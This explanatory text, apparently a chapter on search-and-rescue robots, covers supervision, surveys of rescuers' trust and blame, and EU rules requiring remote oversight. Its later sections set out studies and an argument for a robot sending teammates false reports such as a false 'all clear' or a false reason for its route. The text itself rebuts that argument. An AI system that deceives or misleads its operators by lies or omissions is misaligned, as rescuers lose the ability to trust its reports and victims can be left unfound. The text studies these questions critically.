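When floods destroyed part of Erftstadt in July 2021, small drones inspected houses that responders could not enter, but the ground robot and the largest drone stayed unused. Surmann and colleagues attributed this to the responders' lack of experience with them. The mission commander had to guess whether a robot would help or get in the way. Commanders who had seen the robots in joint exercises were more likely to ask for them.

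### Murphy's case for searching together

Murphy concluded from the search at the World Trade Center that people and robots have to search as a team. In 2004 she called autonomous control unrealistic at the time and undesirable for the near future. She thought small range sensors might eventually let a robot find its own way through rubble. Recognising victims was much harder, since even people had failed to see remains in the pictures. She doubted that software could avoid missing victims without raising a great many false alarms. She recommended software that draws a person's attention to part of a picture and lets them judge it.

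Murphy also argues that rescuers did not trust full autonomy, and that several people assess what a search finds before anyone acts on it. A swarm of small robots that searched a rubble pile and reported to a single operator would bypass those people. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Professor Robin Murphy*, she explains that engineers need to see the robot's pictures as well as a position on a map, because freeing a survivor takes 10 hours on average and sudden release from pressure can kill. Stored pictures could meet part of this need if the robot returns with them.

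The opposing case starts from the robot that stopped 9 to 12 metres from the exit in New York. A robot that can do nothing alone is lost whenever contact fails, and contact may fail at any moment. Murphy accepts this much, saying in Smith's account that robots need the intelligence to notice such trouble, free themselves and resume work with their operators. In an account of what appears to be the same talk by AAAI, a society of AI researchers, she expected cables to mostly disappear, though the robot in La Guaira still had one. Surmann and colleagues also want robots that move by themselves to restore a lost connection, and one of their research drones can already keep flying through a short outage.

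Both sides want a robot that can get itself back into contact, but they disagree about whether it should keep searching first. In the east wing, a robot that turned back when its link failed at minute 3 would have come out safely but never reached the person in room 10. That is a strong argument for letting it continue when nobody else can go in. Murphy's doubt about recognition remains, because the same robot would go on to log room 12 as "nobody found".

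According to the 2021 interview, Murphy's group looked at all the robots it could find in use at disasters and attributed 51% of failures to human error. An advocate of autonomy could argue that a robot driving itself would avoid many of these failures, but Murphy has drawn the opposite conclusion and works on how people and robots interact. The figure alone does not show whether autonomy would reduce failures, because it does not separate steering mistakes from mistakes in planning or setup, and a robot without a driver would add software faults of its own.

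### What the case reports leave out

Few cases exist, and a handful of people wrote up most of them. Murphy's book covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014), and she had by then taken part in 15 deployments. By July 2021 she had deployed robots at 29 disasters. She was also in Cologne and co-wrote the report on it.

The lack of survivors is hard to interpret because the robots searched so few voids. If each of the eight voids in New York had a 1% chance of holding a living person, even a perfect robot would have had a 92% chance of finding nobody. The absence of unsupervised searches is even weaker evidence about whether they could work, because without any attempts there is no success rate to measure.

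Participants also choose how to measure success. Murphy's main measure in New York was that rescuers accepted the robots. Lichtenfeld and colleagues write that their mission probably helped to prevent serious damage, which is plausible, but nobody can know whether the reactor would have exploded. Carnegie Mellon University mentions equipment failures in Venezuela but doesn't say what broke or how long repairs took, which another team would most need to know. It also quotes Choset's belief that no other university could have responded as quickly and effectively.

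Even eyewitnesses disagree about what the robots did. David Platt led a US Army team that joined the New York search on 24 September 2001. Murphy objects that his published account, *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, misrepresents what the robots did before his team was involved. An outsider could check only some of this, because police had banned filming around the rubble and somebody had recorded over the tapes of the two runs on 12 September.

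Failures probably go unreported more often than successes, because a team whose robot stayed in its case has little reason to write a paper. This makes the Cologne report valuable. The failure that matters most to an operator outside is the robot passing a victim without anyone noticing. A team can report such a miss only if it finds out, which would require someone to compare the robot's recording with what the diggers later uncover in the same place.

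### A legal duty to supervise

A European manufacturer that wanted to sell a robot for unsupervised searches would also have to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Annex III requires such a machine to have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information from it and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The information must show fully and accurately what the machine is doing and where, and warn of danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

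The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. But a robot that drives behind a concrete lift shaft and keeps going for 15 minutes cannot send a warning or receive an order to stop. A strict reading would require the robot in the east wing to halt at minute 3. A manufacturer might reply that the function is still active and only the signal is missing. A court or a standards body may have to decide which reading is right.

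The regulation has no general exemption for rescue robots. It exempts machines specially designed for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and some equipment for nuclear installations. A ground robot built for fire brigades fits none of these categories. A research robot loses the laboratory exemption once its team takes it to a real fire. A university that builds a robot for its own use can count as its manufacturer. Robots already on the market before the regulation applies do not have to be rebuilt.

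Each safety requirement applies only where the hazard exists, and the annex allows for machines that cannot fully meet every objective with current technology. A manufacturer could therefore claim that a robot in an evacuated building has nobody to injure, but the person under the table in room 10 makes that claim hard to defend.

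## Surveys of rescuers and the public

No robot is on record as having searched a real disaster site unsupervised, so nobody has seen how rescuers react when one misses a victim. Researchers have instead asked rescuers what they want from robots, how much they would trust them and whom they would blame if one failed. They have also asked members of the public whether a robot may tell a teammate something false if it helps the search.

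### What rescuers want to hear

*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 emergency workers, including firefighters, medical staff, technical operators and commanders, in China, Japan, Germany, Iraq, Italy, Greece, the UK and the US. The questions were about semantic information, which describes what things are, how they relate and what risk they pose. For example, "a gas tank 3 metres from the victim" is semantic information derived from raw data such as a laser scan.

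Respondents each named the three kinds of semantic information they considered most important, and the paper lists the answers without ranking them. They listed the type and extent of the event, the location of people, the hazards and obstacles present, distances, open paths, and resources such as nearby medical centres. The robot in the east wing could supply much of this, including the position of the warm shape in room 10 and the way round the blocked corridor.

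Junior staff, who do the hands-on work, concentrated on objects, locations, distances and risks, while senior staff, who often command, cared more about risks and the wider context. An operator planning a second run therefore needs to know that a door connects rooms 8 and 9, while an incident commander may need to know only about the likely victim, the gas and the number of rooms still to search. But this contrast is based on about six junior and seven senior people, and answers on the survey's rating scales varied little by role.

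On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave semantic information an average of 3.6 for helping to build situation awareness and 3.9 for helping to predict unforeseen emergencies. AI understanding of the scene scored 4, based on how far respondents agreed that it is helpful if an AI agent can understand the situation. This score reflects what respondents want more than their confidence in current robots, since someone could agree completely and still doubt that any existing robot can do this.

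Twenty respondents also said how accurate semantic information would have to be for them to trust it (74.6% on average) and to find it useful (67.8%). Ruan and colleagues interpret these figures as a willingness to work with imperfect information. The figures are hard to turn into a specification, though, because "accuracy" can mean several things. In the earlier example of 100 rooms with two victims, software that called every room empty would be 98% accurate but miss both victims. If accuracy instead means the share of victims found, a detector with 74.6% accuracy would miss about one in four.

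Two respondents gave no figure for the accuracy they required. One would accept any accuracy as long as rescuers were told how reliable the information was, and the other said the requirement depends on the situation.

Ruan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional contacts, and most were well disposed towards robots. An average fire station might be less welcoming.

### Trusting an empty search

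In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) added two drones to exercises by volunteer fire departments in two Swiss towns. One exercise had a simulated building fire and the other a forest fire. The 67 firefighters believed the drones flew themselves, but hidden researchers controlled them. Afterwards the team held 50 interviews, half with fire department members and the rest with bystanders and people who had played victims.

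One firefighter, who might have to search a building again after a robot, expected crews to rely too much on the machine. People would say that "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything", and would have to remind themselves to search again. This is the danger with room 12, but it is only one person's prediction, and the exercises could not test it because they ended with every victim rescued.

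Other firefighters wanted to combine the drones' reports with information they could check themselves. A commander said he would never take a drone on a mission unless he had practised with it ten times. Practice would help most if some exercises included a victim the drone could not detect, because crews who see only successful searches learn to trust the drone when it finds no one.

Dutch fire service staff had a similar worry about AI in general. *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, 2024) reports on three focus groups with 11 people in total. Participants feared that dispatchers would trust a system's advice too much and think less about the situation themselves.

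Many rescuers distinguish between gathering information and making decisions. Fire and rescue participants in *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* would trust robots only with gathering information. As an example of a harmful decision, they described a robot opening a window and feeding the fire with fresh air. In a search, the two roles are hard to separate. If a robot reports that it found nobody in a room and the crew skips the room as a result, the robot has in effect made that decision.

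Thai firefighters interviewed for *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, often preferred to get updates through a dedicated drone pilot. One coordinator explained that the team asked the pilot to confirm ambiguous alerts before acting on them. This works if the pilot can see something that the alert leaves out. But an operator waiting outside the building has only what the robot brought back, and a calm voice on the radio could make "nobody found" sound better confirmed than it is. The operator should therefore report how the robot searched the room along with the result.

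### Who would get the blame

The closest recent figures on blame are for self-driving ambulances. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if such an ambulance crashed.

| Most responsible for the crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
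|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 survey respondents who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility, even though they had been told that the crew would not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite Elish's term for this pattern, the "moral crumple zone", in which people disproportionately blame a human for the failure of a machine that the human could hardly control.

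If fire service staff blame their own colleagues for the actions of a vehicle that drove itself, they may well blame an operator for a robot's error in a room the operator could not see. The comparison is imperfect because a crew on board might still be expected to watch the road and step in, while the operator in the east wing example cannot watch the robot or intervene after minute 3. But the operator still passes on the robot's report, and an incident commander who heard "room 12, nobody found" would remember that it came from the operator.

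Such blame could also keep people from using robots. One respondent in Himeji rejected automated driving for as long as drivers might have to answer for its crashes.

Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, found substantial uncertainty about accountability in two field trials, partly because people were unsure where a drone stood in the chain of command. Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, held workshops on the values at stake in using rescue robots. They warn that when a robot acts unsupervised, it may be unclear whether the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer is responsible for a mistake.

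Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) argue in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that people must remain accountable because robots have no legal standing. In the arrangement they study, the robot recognises morally sensitive situations and hands those decisions to the operator, who can also intervene at any time. A robot out of contact behind a lift shaft cannot hand over decisions, so people have to make them beforehand, for example by choosing whether the robot should exceed its time limit to search one more room.

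Keeping a record of those choices with the robot's log would help investigators assign blame more fairly. If the robot had scanned room 12 only from the doorway, they could use the record and log to tell whether the software had wrongly marked the search complete or the operator had overlooked a warning.

### Three deceptions in an earthquake building

A robot can also send a false report by design. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether this could be acceptable. Participants imagined two teammates searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. Of the participants, 49 imagined deceiving a human teammate, 48 imagined deceiving a robot, and 50 judged a robot that deceived a human.

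All participants considered the same three cases:

- **A false "all clear".** One teammate tells the other that an area is already explored and clear, although this is untrue. The other then goes elsewhere, which saves the two from negotiating who searches where.
- **A false reason for a route.** One teammate takes a roundabout path because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. Instead of listing all the blockages, the teammate says that a particular door is blocked, which is shorter but untrue.
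- **A blocked path.** One teammate needs to get through a locked door and has no key. By blocking the other's route, this teammate forces the other to open the door and take a longer way round.

Participants rated how acceptable each deception was on a five-point scale. They then rated it again, assuming that the team's actions would be replayed afterwards and the teammate would probably find out.

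| Deception | Discovery not mentioned | Discovery likely |
|---|---|---|
| False "all clear" | Split between agreement and disagreement, whoever deceived whom | Little change |
| False reason for a route | More support, with about 60% in favour when the deceived teammate was a robot | Support disappeared unless the deceived teammate was a robot |
| Blocked path | Ambivalent between humans, more support when a robot did it, about 60% in favour when a robot was the victim | Less support, but still most when a robot was the victim |

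Across all the questions, participants judged a robot that deceived a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did the same. They judged deception about 10 percentage points more favourably when the deceived teammate was a robot. On any single question, groups of this size would differ by that much by chance about one time in three. Pooling the questions makes the result more reliable, but less so than the number of answers suggests, because the same people answered every question.

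The extra tolerance applies to lies an operator tells the robot, so it does not support letting a robot lie to its operator. Lies to the robot can also do harm. If an operator hurried the robot on to room 13 by falsely telling it that room 12 was clear, the robot would skip room 12, store it as clear and perhaps list it that way in its report. A relief operator could then believe that the robot had searched the room.

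Chakraborti and Kambhampati also write that most participants were positive or neutral about most of the behaviours. The median answer for the false "all clear" was neutral, so they could equally have written that most participants were negative or neutral about it.

Each question favoured the deception by stating that it improved the team's performance or made the explanation more effective, so participants never had to judge whether it would. They also weren't told that someone had been lying in the area called clear. They judged as deceivers or onlookers, never as the person deceived, which is the operator's position. Their answers suggest how acceptable people find a lie when its benefit is guaranteed, but cannot show whether a real lie would bring that benefit or whether rescuers would keep using the robot after discovering one.

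### The argument for a useful lie

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues consider lies meant to help a team, including false statements that steer a teammate's actions and "white lies" that replace an expensive explanation. Together with the cases in the questionnaire, this gives an argument with three premises:

1. The robot has better information than the operator.
2. The truth takes too long to send or to understand.
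3. A short false message will make the team perform better.

If all three hold, the robot should send the false message. None of them is safe in the east wing.

The robot does have better information about the rooms it entered, but it lacks the office worker's tip. Suppose it used the detector from the 100-room example and assumed that two rooms in 100 hold a victim. After scanning room 12 from the doorway, it would calculate about a 1% chance that someone is inside. An operator who gave the office worker a 50% chance of being right would calculate 37% from the same scan. The robot would therefore calculate that calling the room clear saves a crew time at almost no risk. Its sensors could also be faulty, or the building could have changed since the scan. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that an agent may be confident in its information and still be wrong, so that its lie has consequences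 nobody foresaw.

Scarce bandwidth is a good reason to keep messages short, but a short message can still be true. In the first case of the questionnaire, "You search the right side" is no longer than the lie, "The left side is clear". The lie saves time by leaving the teammate nothing to discuss, but a teammate who had heard a voice on the left would have had a good reason to object. In the second case, Chakraborti and Kambhampati themselves give a true alternative, that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map.

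The weakest premise is that the lie helps the team. A false "clear" may send a crew to room 10 sooner, but it can also end the search for a living man in room 12. Under the American mapping rules described earlier, a search that finds nobody counts as complete by default, so no later step would correct the lie. A false "door blocked" report, given to explain the robot's route, also stays on the map and might send a stretcher team the longer way.

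False reports also make every later message sent over the weak link less useful. As in the earlier example, a truthful "clear" after a full search lowers a 50% chance that somebody is in a room to about 10%. If the operator learns that the robot calls one room in five clear without searching it, the same message lowers the chance only to 23%. The operator cannot tell which reports are false and has to doubt them all, so crews would have to search again rooms that the robot had searched properly.

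Rescuers are also likely to discover the deception, because the robot's log shows where it went and they may eventually open the rooms. The relevant survey answers are therefore those about probable discovery, which were less favourable to the false reason and the blocked path. Sreedharan and colleagues expect that people may judge a robot more harshly for a lie than for an unintended mistake. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 77% of participants said that even mistakes reduce trust if the robot does not acknowledge them.

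Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot with a doctor who withholds bad news or prescribes a placebo. These practices once had wide support because people believed the truth could harm a patient's recovery, but support has fallen among both doctors and patients. The ethical guidance they cite now limits placebos to rare cases in which the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. A robot would not meet the condition about alternatives if it could send a true message of the same length.

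In Chester v Afshar (2004), a court found a surgeon at fault for not disclosing a 1–2% risk of paralysis. By that standard, even the robot's estimate of a 1% chance that someone is in room 12 would be worth reporting.

The philosopher Sissela Bok warns of "cumulative harm" from deception in medicine. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and patients lose that trust as the practice becomes known. The problem is worse for a robot, because a rule that permits lying would apply to every machine running the same software. Once one fire brigade discovered the rule, others would have reason to doubt their robots too.

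An operator could agree to some inaccuracy in advance. For example, a team could decide that "blocked" also covers anything that would take more than two minutes to clear. An operator who knows this is not deceived, but everyone who later reads the map has to know it too.

### False, partial and simplified reports

Sreedharan and colleagues use "lie" to mean information that the agent knows to be false. For a robot, this can only mean that the message contradicts the robot's own record. A robot that mistakes a plastic sheet for a wall and reports a wall is wrong, but it has not lied. Three possible messages about room 12 show how a lie differs from an omission and from a true simplification.

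| Message | Compared with the robot's record | What the operator would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | Contradicts it, because shelves hid the floor | Send nobody |
| "Nobody found" | Agrees with it, but omits the shelves | Send nobody |
| "Searched in part, floor hidden" | Agrees with it, and omits only details such as the scan angle | Arrange another search |

The omission is as dangerous as the lie for the man behind the shelves, and it is harder to catch. Software could compare each message with the log and block any contradiction, which would stop "clear" but let "nobody found" through. To catch the omission, somebody has to ask whether the missing detail would change what the operator does.

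Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal explanations described earlier could also be called lies by omission, because they may rely on false beliefs the person still holds.

Most questionnaire participants approved of true simplifications. They judged the explanation that the two blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map, knowing that the teammate had not used this fact to plan the route. When both teammates were human, more than half approved and only 15% objected. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and higher still when a robot received it.

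That statement correctly describes the building, but it would be a false explanation of how the software chose the route. A stretcher team needs only the fact about the building, but the robot must also keep the original log so that an engineer can find out why it turned left.

A simplification should also make clear whom it applies to, since a firefighter may be able to climb through a window where a tracked robot cannot get through.
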